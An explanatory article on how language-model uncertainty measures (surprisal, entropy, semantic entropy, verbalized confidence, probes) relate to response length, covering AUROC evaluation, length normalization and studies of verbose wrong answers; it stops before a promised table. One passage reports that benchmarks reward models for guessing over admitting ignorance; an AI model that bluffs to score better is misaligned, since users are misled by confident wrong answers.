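# Response length and uncertainty in language models

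## Measuring uncertainty and length in language models

Large language models, the text-producing computer programs behind ChatGPT and Claude, answer questions on almost any subject. Some of their answers are wrong, and a wrong answer usually reads as smoothly as a right one. Researchers have therefore devised uncertainty measures, which are numbers meant to be higher when an answer is more likely to be wrong. Models often write more on the questions they get wrong, so the amount of text can itself be a warning sign. Many uncertainty measures also rise or fall with the amount of text they score, so a measure may look informative when it mostly reflects length.

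### How a model writes, and when it is unsure

A language model generates text one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word, often three or four characters long. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the question and everything written so far. The software that runs the model picks one token based on these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step until it picks a special token that ends the reply. Almost all of the probability is on "Paris" after "The capital of France is", but it is spread over hundreds of words after "A good name for a cat is". The choice is usually partly random, so the same question can get different answers on different runs.

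Calling a model "unsure" refers to that spread and implies nothing about feelings. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) give a medical example in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. When asked what the drug sotorasib targets, a model given identical instructions sometimes correctly answers KRAS G12C and sometimes incorrectly answers KRAS G12D, so the answer a user sees depends on chance.

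Spread can have causes other than missing knowledge. The probability may split between two wordings of the same answer, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", or the question may have many good answers, as with the cat. Specialists call uncertainty that lies in the data itself aleatoric, and uncertainty that comes from limited information epistemic. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) points out that token probabilities alone cannot separate the two. A model can also be wrong with hardly any spread, which is harder to catch. For example, if it has picked up a common misconception from its training data, it may give the same wrong answer every time.

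Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that training and benchmarks discourage models from writing "I don't know" when the probability is scattered across possible answers. Most tests give credit for a lucky guess and none for "I don't know", so a model that guesses gets a better score, like a student who guesses on a hard exam.

### Four families of measure

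Token-level measures of uncertainty use the probabilities the model gave to the tokens it wrote. Suppose a reply has three tokens, with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. The sequence probability is their product, 0.36. The negative natural logarithm of 0.36, about 1.02, is the summed surprisal. Dividing it by the three tokens gives the mean surprisal, about 0.34, and the exponential of that, about 1.41, is the perplexity. Each additional token multiplies the sequence probability by at most 1, so longer texts tend to look less certain on this measure, whatever their content. Mean surprisal divides by length to counter this, with mixed success.

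Predictive entropy takes in the tokens the model could have written as well as the one it did write. At a single position it is H = −Σ p ln p, with the sum running over the whole vocabulary. Two candidate tokens at 0.5 each give an entropy of 0.69; if one has 0.99 and the other 0.01, the entropy is only 0.06. Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *U-Space*, average this number over all the tokens of a model's reasoning, and "predictive entropy" below means an average of this kind. (The name is a trap for anyone who reads the older papers: Farquhar and colleagues use it for the spread over entire outputs.)

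Sampled measures compare a model's answers to the same question across several runs. If seven of eight runs end in 42, the agreement is 7/8. That works for numbers and multiple-choice letters, but two free-text answers can have the same meaning and share hardly a word. Semantic entropy therefore groups answers by meaning and computes the entropy over the groups. In the main experiments of Farquhar and colleagues, the model answers each question ten times, and another language model judges whether two answers imply each other. If they do, they go into the same group, as "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" would. In the simplest version, which only counts answers, six replies meaning G12C and four meaning G12D would give an entropy of −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4), about 0.67. Ten paraphrases of a single answer would give zero.

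They would also give zero if that single answer were wrong. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) shows that this happens more with models that reason at length before they answer. Althoubi measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem match, using two sizes of the open model Qwen3 with its reasoning mode on and off. Reasoning raised that rate in all ten comparisons, for example from 0.379 to 0.509 for the smaller model on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Agreement was still the strongest single signal tested, so the finding is more a reason to treat unanimous answers with care than to drop the method.

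The third family, verbalized confidence, is what a model states when asked how sure it is. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) shows the model its earlier answer and offers ten classes, from "No chance" (0 to 10%) to "Almost certain" (90 to 100%). Other prompts request a bare number. Stated confidence can be far too high. In the audit *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), the main models answered only 16 to 29% of questions correctly on MMLU-Pro, a ten-option exam, and their average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points higher than their accuracy. Still, stated confidence reflects more than the token probabilities. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) traced it in Google's Gemma 3 27B to internal activity at the line break just after the answer. That activity explained a good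 deal of the variation in stated confidence that token probabilities did not.

A learned probe is a small statistical model that predicts directly from the network's internal activity whether an answer will be right. Researchers train it on questions with known answers. The probe in *No Answer Needed* (2025) makes its prediction from the question alone, before the model has written anything. It needs one pass through the network, whereas measures based on sampling typically need 10 to 20 answers. But when Farquhar and colleagues trained a probe on one set of questions and applied it to another, its performance fell.

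The choice among these families depends largely on access. Probes require the network's internals and token-level measures require its probabilities, and most deployed models expose neither. *SELFDOUBT*, a 2026 paper on this problem, describes practitioners as having few reliable signals left for commercial reasoning models. Length can be measured from the text alone, which explains much of its appeal.

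### Answer length, trace length and hedges

"Length" covers three different quantities in this research, and a finding about one need not carry over to another.

Answer length counts only the tokens in a model's reply, such as "It launched in 1998" in response to a question about when a television company launched its digital service. A reasoning model first writes out its working, in which it might list candidate dates, check them against each other, and start again. This working is the reasoning trace, and its size is the trace length. The two lengths can differ greatly. The one-sentence answers that Farquhar and colleagues studied averaged 96 characters, while Althoubi allowed his models up to 32,768 tokens per response. Some studies count everything a model generates, which for a reasoning model is often mostly trace. If a model without a separate trace works through a problem inside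 its reply, that working counts toward the answer length.

Hedges are words that express doubt, such as "maybe" or "perhaps". "I think it probably launched in 1998, but I am not certain" gives the same date as "It launched in 1998" in three times as many words. These extra words add to the length of the answer or reasoning trace, so hedge counts and token counts tend to rise together. Hedges differ from verbalized confidence because a model produces them without being asked for a confidence estimate. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) groups both under "verbalization", whereas *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) treats hedging words, numeric scores and a plain "I don't know" as separate expressions of uncertainty. Separating them is more useful for studying length, since a numeric score takes up a few tokens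 whatever its value, whereas the length of hedging varies.

### How researchers test a measure

Nobody can look up a model's true uncertainty, so researchers test a measure against the model's errors. They collect answers to questions with known solutions, compute an uncertainty score for each answer, and use a grader to label each answer right or wrong. The grader may be a rule, such as an exact match with the reference solution, or another language model that acts as judge. (A grader that itself favors short or long answers can spoil the test.)

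The usual summary of the result is the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The name comes from a graph, but there is a simpler way to read it, which Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, write as a probability:

AUROC = P(score of a right answer < score of a wrong answer)

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, counting a tie as half. Suppose two right answers score 0.2 and 0.6, and two wrong ones score 0.5 and 0.9. The wrong answer at 0.9 scores higher than both right ones, while the wrong answer at 0.5 scores higher than only the one at 0.2. The wrong answer therefore scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect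 measure gives 1.

This calculation uses only the order of the scores, so any number can serve as the score. If the same four answers were 20, 60, 50 and 90 tokens long, using length as the score would also give 0.75.

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its rate of success, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. AUROC instead measures ranking, which requires only that wrong answers get higher uncertainty than right ones. *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* (Devic, Peale and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that states 70% confidence on every question and gets 70% of them right. This model is perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence can't be used to tell its wrong answers from its right ones.

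In practice, scores are well below 1. Farquhar and colleagues reported an average of 0.790 for semantic entropy on 2023 models such as LLaMA 2, compared with 0.691 for an entropy measure that ignored meaning. Braun and colleagues found a smaller difference on three newer reasoning models, where semantic entropy from ten sampled answers scored 0.678 and mean predictive entropy from a single response scored 0.673.

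Part of the shortfall comes from lucky guesses rather than from the measure. A model gets some multiple-choice answers right by chance, and no score computed from its output can distinguish those answers from knowledge. Althoubi calculates the resulting ceiling on AUROC from the model's accuracy, a, and the success rate by chance, c. If the model either knows the answer or guesses evenly among the options, it knows a fraction K = (a − c)/(1 − c) of the questions, and its best possible AUROC is K/a + ½(1 − K)c/a. Gemma 3 12B had an accuracy of 0.386 on a hard four-option science test, which puts the ceiling at 0.735. Its agreement score of 0.605 is much closer to that ceiling than to 1.

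The set-up of a test can also determine which measure performs better. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) held the answers of five open models fixed and changed only the text preceding those answers when computing token probabilities. The token-level score averaged an AUROC of 0.568 when the answers followed the bare question, well below verbalized confidence at 0.702. It averaged 0.757, above verbalized confidence, when the answers followed the prompt that had produced them. A small gap between two measures in a single study is therefore weak evidence about which is better.

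### Length as signal and as confound

If response length predicts error, anyone who can see the text can use length to help detect errors. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that simple length statistics often matched or beat more elaborate detectors of false answers.

The other question is whether the other measures on the list look good only because they track length. An AUROC normally compares answers to different questions. If harder questions lead to both longer answers and more errors, then any quantity that grows with the text, even the number of commas, will rank the errors fairly well. In that case length is a confound, a hidden third factor that makes a measure appear to detect something it does not.

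The length of a response can be related to its quality but not to its measured uncertainty, or the other way round. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), one model's rate of false content rose from 0.27 in the shortest fifth of its responses to 0.85 in the longest, but the uncertainty measures showed no recurring dependence on length. In *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) found that the quality of translations by the 2024 model Llama 3.1 8B was largely unrelated to their length, although longer translations were still less certain when measured by sequence probability.

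Length can be a useful signal of uncertainty and also a confounder in other uncertainty scores, as experiments by Braun and colleagues illustrate. They ran three reasoning models on 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks and used the number of generated tokens as an uncertainty score. Token count reached an AUROC of 0.686. TokUR, which makes small random changes to the model's weights and checks how the token probabilities respond, reached 0.696 but needs much more computation. The researchers then sorted the responses into ten groups of similar length and computed the AUROC within each group. The AUROC of token count fell to 0.524, because little variation in length was left. TokUR fell to 0.602, so about half of its advantage over guessing had come from differences in length. Predictive entropy lost only 0.015. The information that TokUR lost did help to find wrong answers, but counting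 tokens would have supplied it without the extra computation.

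## How uncertainty scores depend on length by their arithmetic

Some of the dependence on length follows from the formulas alone, so it would appear with any model and any set of questions. A token-level score combines one number per token into a single number. Adding the numbers makes long responses look uncertain. Averaging them removes that effect but introduces others, and researchers still disagree about which to use.

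### Why the sum grows

Take a response y of T tokens to a question x, with token probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on. Its sequence probability is

P(y | x) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T

and its summed surprisal is

S = −ln P(y | x) = −ln p₁ − ln p₂ − … − ln p_T

None of these terms can be negative, so each extra token raises S or, if its probability is exactly 1, leaves it unchanged. Even a later sentence that confirms the answer cannot lower S.

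If the T tokens of a response have an average surprisal of h, the total surprisal is S = hT and the sequence probability is e^(−hT). *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) points out that the probability shrinks exponentially with length while its negative logarithm grows linearly. With h = 0.05, or a typical token probability of about 0.95, the sequence probability is 0.37 for a 20-token response and 0.00005 for a 200-token response. The low probability of the longer response need not mean that the model is in doubt, because there are a great many ways to write a paragraph and each gets a small share of the probability.

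The same thing happens with entropy. The entropy chain rule splits the entropy of a whole response into one term per position:

H(Y | x) = H(Y₁ | x) + H(Y₂ | x, Y₁) + … + H(Y_T | x, Y₁, …, Y_T₋₁)

The entropy of a whole response is a sum with one term per position. Each term is the entropy of the next-token distribution at that position, averaged over the beginnings the model might have written. Like surprisal, it can't be negative. If the model is split evenly between two tokens at each of ten positions, the total is 10 × 0.69, or 6.9, and at twenty positions it is 13.9. This sum is closely related to the sum of surprisals, because the entropy at a position is the expected surprisal there before the model picks a token. In *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, Malinin and Gales (2020) used the chain rule to estimate the uncertainty of whole sentences from token-level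 numbers, and divided by length to compare short sentences with long ones. Braun and colleagues average the entropy over a reasoning trace for the same reason.

### What dividing by length does

The mean surprisal is the total surprisal S divided by the number of tokens T. *MARS* (2024), a paper on scoring answers by their meaning, writes the corresponding probability as a product in which every token's probability has the exponent 1/T. This is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, and it gives each token the same weight. It is no longer a probability, because its values for all possible responses can add up to more than 1. Suppose a model writes exactly two tokens and is split evenly between two options each time. Each of the four possible responses has a sequence probability of 0.25, and these add up to 1, but each has a geometric mean of 0.5, and those add up to 2.

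The following four invented responses show how far apart the sum and the mean can be.

| Response | Sequence probability | Summed surprisal | Mean surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 tokens at 0.8 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| 20 tokens at 0.95 | 0.36 | 1.03 | 0.05 |
| 1 token at 0.3 and 4 at 0.99 | 0.29 | 1.24 | 0.25 |
| 1 token at 0.3 and 39 at 0.99 | 0.20 | 1.60 | 0.04 |

Suppose one response has 3 tokens with probability 0.8 each and another has 20 tokens with probability 0.95 each. The longer response is less certain by the sum of negative log-probabilities, but the shorter one is less certain by the mean, by a factor of about four. The two rankings differ only because of length. If the longer response had 13 tokens or fewer, it would be the more certain one by both scores.

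Which order is right depends on whether a different token would make the response wrong. In a serial number, one wrong character spoils the whole response. If the model's probabilities are accurate, the chance of a faultless response is then the sequence probability, 0.51 for one response and 0.36 for the other, and the sum ranks them correctly. But if the 20 tokens are an ordinary sentence and the model was uncertain only about the wording, the remaining probability belongs to paraphrases that would have been just as correct, so the sum overstates the uncertainty.

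The last two rows of the table show a different problem, dilution. Imagine that the token at 0.3 is the year in an answer about when something happened, and that everything else is filler the model was almost sure of. With 4 filler tokens the mean is 0.25. With 39 it is 0.04, although the model's doubt about the year is exactly the same. In general, if the doubtful token has surprisal d and each filler token has surprisal f, the mean is f + (d − f)/T, which slides towards f as the text gets longer. A 5-token answer with every token at 0.9 has a mean of 0.11, so by this score it is *less* certain than the 40-token answer with the doubtful year. (Braun and colleagues tried padding on real models, adding irrelevant filler to the reasoning while the question and answer stayed fixed.)

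Filler distorts the sum less here, raising it only from 1.24 to 1.60. But after about 120 filler tokens with probability 0.99, the filler contributes as much to the sum as the doubtful token does. In a reasoning trace with 5,000 such tokens, the filler would contribute about 50 and the doubtful token 1.2, so the sum would depend almost entirely on the number of tokens.

Dilution is one way an average can still depend on length. More generally, an average is independent of length only if the tokens in long responses are, on average, as surprising as those in short ones, which isn't guaranteed. For Llama 3.1 8B, Vashurin and colleagues found that perplexity and mean predictive entropy mostly fell as texts got longer, the reverse of the trend for sequence probability. They also warn that dividing by length can overcorrect and penalize short texts instead.

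Kuhn and colleagues interpret length normalization as an assertion that expected uncertainty does not depend on length. This is sometimes roughly true. It is less plausible for trivia questions, where the reference answer is typically a few words and a model that writes a long sentence may well be more uncertain. In that case, dividing by length discards useful information about the model's uncertainty.

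### Where length enters sampled measures

Measures that compare several answers to the same question can depend on length both when they weight the answers and when they decide which answers match.

The weighting matters for semantic entropy. In the original version by Kuhn and colleagues, the probability of a meaning is the total sequence probability of the sampled answers that express it. The score is then the average of −ln P over the groups of answers:

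SE ≈ −(1/n) × [ln P(C₁) + … + ln P(C_n)]

Here C₁ to C_n are the n groups. Suppose a model gives two answers with different meanings, one with 3 tokens at probability 0.8 each and one with 20 tokens at 0.95 each. The score is the average of their negative log-probabilities, 0.67 and 1.03, which is 0.85. If the second answer has 60 tokens at 0.95 each, the score rises to 1.87, although the two answers still disagree. Santilli and colleagues make the same point about the simpler entropy that ignores meaning, since it also multiplies token probabilities.

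Kuhn and colleagues therefore use length-normalized likelihoods in some cases. In the example, this gives 0.14 for both versions. The alternative is to ignore the likelihoods and count the answers in each group. One answer in each of two groups gives an entropy of 0.69, however long the answers are.

Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter (2024), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*, compared these options on six models and three sets of questions, with ten sampled answers per question. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.690 with ordinary likelihoods, 0.703 with length-normalized ones and 0.707 with counts alone. Normalizing also raised the average AUROC of the entropy that ignores meaning, from 0.677 to 0.689. The gains were small, but removing the summed likelihood did not hurt the sampled measures on average and probably helped them.

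Length also makes some of these scores noisier. Aichberger and colleagues derive how many samples are enough to estimate the entropy over whole outputs to a given precision. The number grows with the square of the range of the log-probabilities, which can widen as the text gets longer. If the range doubles, guaranteeing the same precision takes four times as many samples. This is a worst-case bound, so the increase needed in practice may be smaller, but ten samples are likely to give a less precise estimate of this entropy for a paragraph than for a name.

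Counting the different answers a model gives avoids these arithmetic effects of length. However, it requires judging whether two answers mean the same, which gets harder as the texts get longer. Kuhn and colleagues used a small language model to judge this and checked it by hand on 300 generated answers. It was right 92.7% of the time on one set of questions and 95.5% on another, but those questions mostly have brief answers. Vashurin and colleagues note that the models used for such comparisons are often trained on short texts and are less reliable on long ones.

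Long answers are harder to group by meaning, even for a perfect judge, because they contain more that could differ. Suppose two sampled biographies agree on any single fact with a probability of 0.95, independently of the other facts. The probability that they agree on all of 20 facts is only 0.36. A rule that requires agreement on every fact would then put most pairs in separate groups, and a model that is fairly consistent on each fact would look very inconsistent. Malinin and Gales suspected a similar bias in measures that compare wording instead of meaning, since longer texts have more chances to mismatch. Farquhar and colleagues avoided this problem for biographies by breaking each text into factual claims and testing each claim separately, so that they were again comparing short answers.

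### How normalization came from machine translation

Dividing by length began as a fix for translation programs. Like language models, these programs give each possible translation a probability, token by token, and they search for the one with the highest total. They usually use beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the best partial translations at each step. Keeping more of them makes the search more thorough, so it should give better translations.

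A more thorough search can produce worse translations. *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation* (Murray and Chiang, 2018) studied a Russian–English system in which keeping 1,000 candidates instead of 10 cut the BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation, from 24.9 to 3.7. The output had less than a third of the words it should have had, and 37.3% of the translations were empty. An empty translation consists of a single token, the one that ends the text. Even if that token is very improbable at the start, a full sentence can easily have a lower total probability, because the probabilities of all its words are multiplied together. A narrow search hides the problem by discarding the empty translation early, whereas a thorough search finds it.

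Murray and Chiang describe three corrections then in use. The first divided the summed log-probability by the number of tokens, an idea translation researchers took from work on recognizing chords in audio. Google's translation system used a softer version, dividing by ((5 + T)/6)^α, where α sets the strength of the correction. The third added a fixed reward γ for each word. With 1,000 candidates, plain division brought the quality score back to 25.3, and a tuned reward to 25.7. Murray and Chiang still thought it strange that dividing by length changes the model's scores without a matching change to its training.

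The two softer repairs also have no neutral setting. Under Google's formula, the 3-token and 20-token responses from the table swap places when α reaches about 0.37, and there is no arithmetical reason to prefer a value on either side of that point. The word reward in effect subtracts γ from the surprisal of every token, so only tokens with surprisal above γ add to the total. The regression correction of Vashurin and colleagues similarly subtracts a line fitted to length.

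All these repairs were for choosing between translations of the same sentence. Malinin and Gales instead divided by length to find which of many different sentences a system had probably got wrong. They tested groups of translation and speech-recognition models and measured success on a scale where 0 means uninformative and 100 means perfect. Dividing by length raised the score of an entropy estimate based on the tokens the system actually wrote from 30.7 to 46.6 on English–German translation and from 26.6 to 66.8 on recordings of meetings.

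There was one clear exception, when Malinin and Gales gave the English–German system French sentences to test whether its uncertainty could be used to detect unfamiliar input. Without normalization, the same estimate had an AUROC of 0.509 for telling French from ordinary input, about as good as guessing. With normalization, the AUROC fell to 0.217, so the French sentences usually got lower uncertainty scores than the English ones. The system mostly copied the French words into its output with high confidence. Malinin and Gales think that longer sentences were more likely to include a word that the system failed to copy, where the uncertainty would jump, and that averaging hid those jumps, which would make this an example of dilution in a real system.

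### The dispute over normalizing

The case for normalizing is strongest when texts are long or vary widely in length, because an unnormalized sum over thousands of tokens mostly measures the number of tokens, as the filler calculation shows. In Braun and colleagues' experiments on reasoning traces, mean surprisal had an AUROC of 0.669, which fell by only 0.016 when they compared responses of similar length. The small drop shows that the mean measures more than length. It doesn't show that the mean beats the sum on long traces, because they did not test the sum.

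One argument against normalizing is that it lacks a foundation. Kuhn and colleagues wrote in 2023 that it had "little theoretical justification" despite its successes. Aichberger and colleagues go further and give a theory in which length never appears. They start from scoring rules, which are penalties for a probabilistic forecast once the outcome is known. The logarithmic rule sets the penalty to the surprisal of the outcome. The expected penalty is then the entropy over all possible outputs, which takes many samples to estimate. The zero-one rule is cruder: the penalty is 0 if the outcome was the forecaster's top choice and 1 if it was anything else. The expected penalty under this rule is

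1 − P(y* | x)

where y* is the model's most likely output. Ranking questions by this number is the same as ranking them by the summed surprisal of y*. Dividing by length would change the ranking, and the theory provides no reason to do it.

Finding y* exactly would mean searching through every possible text. Aichberger and colleagues instead let the model take the most probable token at each step, which is called greedy decoding, and add up the surprisals. They call the result G-NLL. (Other papers use the name maximum sequence probability, or MSP, for the score of y* itself, and *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) sets out the formulas for MSP, G-NLL and perplexity side by side. Readers should check the definition each time, because in Braun and colleagues MSP stands for maximum *softmax* probability, a different score based on the highest next-token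 probabilities.)

In tests by Aichberger and colleagues, G-NLL had an average AUROC of 0.721, higher than every measure based on ten samples. They also tested it with and without division by length, on short phrases and on full sentences, and the undivided version scored higher in all 18 comparisons. The gap was small for short phrases, for example 0.824 against 0.811, and much larger for some full sentences, where it reached 0.649 against 0.529. They attribute this to dilution. Most tokens are easy to predict, so averaging reduces the effect of the few improbable ones that are informative about the answer.

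This isn't settled. The longest answers in these tests were single sentences, so the results don't show whether the finding holds for reasoning traces. The comparison also did not hold length fixed, so some of the sum's lead over the mean may come from its built-in length term.

The theory calls for the single most likely output, but in Murray and Chiang's translation system, a more thorough search for that output often ended with an empty sentence. Aichberger and colleagues tried a somewhat wider search, with five candidates. The AUROC mostly held steady or improved for short phrases but fell for full sentences in all six models, for example from 0.649 to 0.591. The wider search also changed the answers that the researchers graded, so the drop could have several causes. One possible cause is a pull towards shorter outputs, so greedy decoding may work well partly because it searches less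 thoroughly.

A more recent comparison also favors the sum. *UMAS* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) studied systems in which several copies of a model answer a question, then revise their answers after reading one another's. It applied a range of standard uncertainty measures to the final output of two such systems on five benchmarks. Summed surprisal beat perplexity in 19 of 20 comparisons. Its average AUROC was 0.627 with Llama 4 Scout, against 0.585 for perplexity, and 0.615 with GPT-4o mini, against 0.535. Neither measure did much better than guessing, which gives an AUROC of 0.5, and this comparison also did not hold length fixed.

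A third position is that both sides are treating tokens too equally. The mean gives every token a weight of 1/T, and the sum gives every token a weight of 1. *MARS* and related methods weight tokens by how much they contribute to the meaning of the answer:

score = w₁ × (−ln p₁) + … + w_T × (−ln p_T), with the weights adding up to 1

In the example of the answer with the doubtful year, if the year has a weight of 0.9 and the filler tokens share the remaining 0.1, the score is 1.08 whether there are 4 filler tokens or 39. The weighting removes both the dilution seen in a plain average and the growth seen in a sum. This only works if the weights are right, and another procedure has to supply them. A method that put most of the weight on the wrong noun would hide the doubt about the year more than a plain average does.

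Semantic entropy partly reduces the influence of unimportant words without explicit weights, because it groups answers that differ only in those words. Kuhn and colleagues concede that the probabilities of those words still affect the score too much. Another variant, SentSAR, weights whole sampled answers by how similar they are to one another. In tests by Li and colleagues, it did slightly better than the plain sum with GPT-4o mini (0.626 against 0.615) but much worse with Llama 4 Scout (0.553 against 0.627).

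## Observed answers: do unsure models write more?

Whether models write more when they are unsure is a question about their behavior, separate from the arithmetic that can make a score depend on length. Most of the evidence comes from collecting answers, sorting them by length and counting the errors. Wrong answers are longer in many of these collections, but not all. Even where they are longer, uncertainty may not be the cause, because long answers often come from different questions than short ones and make more statements that could be wrong.

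### Extra words in short answers

Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024), in *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, asked 14 models for answers of a few words and studied the cases where the models wrote more. They use the term "verbosity compensation" for when a model asked to be brief gives an answer that could be shortened without loss of meaning, and they compare it to the way people hesitate when unsure. The models are from 2023 and 2024 and include GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3. Their 2025 workshop version, *Demystify Verbosity Compensation Behavior of Large Language Models*, reaches the same conclusions.

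The questions came from five datasets, with 410 to 500 questions each. In four, the model had to find the answer in a long text: research papers (Qasper), books and film scripts (NarrativeQA), sets of passages that it had to combine (LongBench), or 30 documents with the answer in the middle (NQ30). The fifth was a version of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, that showed the options only as hints. Zhang and colleagues kept only questions whose reference answer had fewer than four words, so a long correct answer cannot explain a long response. The prompt asked for a three-word phrase and told the model not to repeat the question or explain its answer.

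A response counted as verbose if it had more than three tokens. Judging by the published examples, the tokens were whole words and punctuation marks, not the smaller units that models produce. "34,432 users" counted as concise, while "13 times larger" counted as verbose because the model put it in quotation marks.

By this rule every model was verbose on every dataset. Llama 3 70B had the lowest average rate, 13.62%, and Mistral 7B the highest, 74.19%. The second figure is probably a mistake, since none of Mistral's rates on the five datasets is above 64%, and they average about 50%. GPT-4o averaged 29.39%. (The abstract's figure of 50.40% for GPT-4 is GPT-4o's rate on NarrativeQA alone.)

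Verbose responses were also worse. Zhang and colleagues scored each response by recall, the share of the reference answer's words that it contains. This favors long responses because they have more chances to include the right words. Even so, recall was lower for verbose responses by an average of 12.07 points across all models and datasets, and 20.34 points on Qasper. The largest gap was 27.61 points, for Llama 3 70B on Qasper, where recall was 55.79% for concise responses and 28.19% for verbose ones. In 7 of the 70 combinations of model and dataset, verbose responses did better, by up to 9.43 points.

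More capable models did not reliably have smaller gaps. Zhang and colleagues divided each model's gap by its average recall and compared the result with its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two models' answers. The correlations ranged from −0.34 to 0.09 across the five datasets. Models that can take in longer inputs tended to have smaller gaps on NarrativeQA, which uses very long texts (a correlation of −0.61), but not on MMLU (0.13). Each correlation is based on only 14 models.

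To see what the extra words were, the researchers took six combinations of model and dataset, read the verbose responses that were not fully correct, and sorted them into five types.

| Type | What the question asked for | Reference answer | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | The size of a dataset | 3029 | It is very large |
| Repeating the question | The genus with more species, Dracula or Pistacia | Dracula | Pistacia has more species |
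| Enumerating | The costumes some teenagers have to wear | Bunny costumes | Pig, donkey, rabbit |
| Extra detail | The American football player with the quickest 40-yard sprint | Jakeem Grant | Chris Johnson 4.24 seconds |
| Extra formatting | The activities that occur in a place | alleged phenomena | "Disappearances folklore" |

The mix of behaviors depended on the model and the questions. Gemini 1.5 Flash most often repeated the question on MMLU (67.86% of the responses examined) but most often listed several candidate answers on Qasper (47.62%).

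### Hesitation or a missed format?

Only some of these types look like hesitation. A model that lists a pig, a donkey and a rabbit may be covering several possibilities, and "It is very large" avoids committing to a number. But "Pistacia has more species" is as definite as "Pistacia", and the quotation marks in the last example are unrelated to doubt. Those responses look more like failures to follow the requested format. A weak model might get both the format and the answer wrong for unrelated reasons.

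Zhang and colleagues therefore measured uncertainty directly. They used perplexity for three open models. For one closed model, they scored several sampled answers with a measure that works roughly like a count of their different meanings. Uncertainty rose with response length in all four models, most sharply at around three tokens. Padding alone cannot explain the rise in perplexity, because predictable filler lowers perplexity.

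One proposed explanation concerns the first token. When a model is sure of the answer, one informative token has nearly all the probability. When it is unsure, the probability is spread out, and a common but uninformative word may be the most likely. A reply cannot grammatically end on a word like "Average", so the model has to keep going.

They illustrate this with six responses by Llama 3 8B. Asked how many people took part in a measurement of user satisfaction, the model gave "34" a probability of 0.98 as the first token and correctly answered "34,432 users". Asked for the average length of some sentences, it gave "Average" a probability of 0.48, a quotation mark 0.29, "15" 0.18 and "9" 0.03. It answered "Average sentence length: 16.5 words", but the correct figure was 15.5. The entropy over the five most likely first tokens is 0.12 for the first question and 1.2 for the second.

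However, most of the entropy in the second case comes from different ways to begin the response. Between the two numbers alone, "15" was five times as likely as "9". In another verbose example, the probability was split mainly between a quotation mark (0.59) and "13" (0.36), and the response was "13 times larger" in quotation marks. Both openings probably lead to the same answer, so this spread is mostly about punctuation, but it would still raise both the measured uncertainty and the token count.

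Later evidence suggests that the first token has at most a small effect on the length of short answers. *The First Token Knows* (2026) compared a confidence score based on the first token with answer length, for three models on two sets of trivia questions. Lower confidence went with longer answers, as expected under the proposed mechanism, but the correlations were only −0.11 to −0.25, so confidence accounted for at most about 6% of the variation in length. With correctness held fixed, the correlations shrank to between −0.02 and −0.04 on one set and between −0.05 and −0.18 on the other. Holding correctness fixed may remove part of a real effect, because doubt also leads to errors, but the correlations were weak even without this control.

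Zhang and colleagues also varied the prompt for Llama 3 8B, which helps to separate the effects of format and difficulty. When they replaced the detailed instructions with a plain request to be as concise as possible, the recall gap widened from 13.57 to 17.78 points on MMLU and from 4.39 to 9.73 on Qasper. The averages they report imply that the share of verbose responses on MMLU also rose, from 21% to 39%. The wording of the instruction therefore strongly affects how often a model is verbose. Failure to follow the format explains much of this effect, but not why the verbose responses were worse under every prompt tried.

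The questions could still explain the second fact, since some may be both harder to answer and harder to answer briefly. To reduce this problem, Zhang and colleagues pooled the responses of all 14 models to the same questions. The gap shrank on four of the five datasets but remained between 6.10 and 16.22 points. However, the pooled gap could also reflect differences between the models, since the wordier models may be the less accurate ones.

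When Zhang and colleagues cut Llama 3 8B's verbose responses on Qasper to their first four tokens, recall fell only from 44.93% to 43.13%. If the answer was not in the first few words, it usually did not come later. Verbosity is therefore a warning sign in this setting, and the researchers used it to decide when to pass a question to a stronger model. The study does not establish that uncertainty caused the models to write more.

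### Longer answers about chest X-rays

Most people don't limit a model's responses to three words. Wang and Li (2026), in *HalluCXR*, tested length as a warning sign of errors in longer responses. They gave 856 chest X-rays to six vision-language models, which take images as well as text. In separate requests for each image, they asked for an open-ended report of all visible findings, a yes-or-no answer about one finding with a brief explanation, and a list of possible diagnoses, which produced 15,408 responses in total. They counted a response as an error if a keyword check against 12 labeled findings showed that it reported an absent finding or omitted one that was present.

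Responses with errors averaged 1,297 characters, and those without errors averaged 402. As an uncertainty score, length had an AUROC of 0.782 over all responses and between 0.712 and 0.908 for individual models. Wang and Li propose using length as an easily computed trigger for human review.

Much of this comes from the type of request. The table shows the average length and error rate of two of the models, and the AUROC of length among responses to the same type of request.

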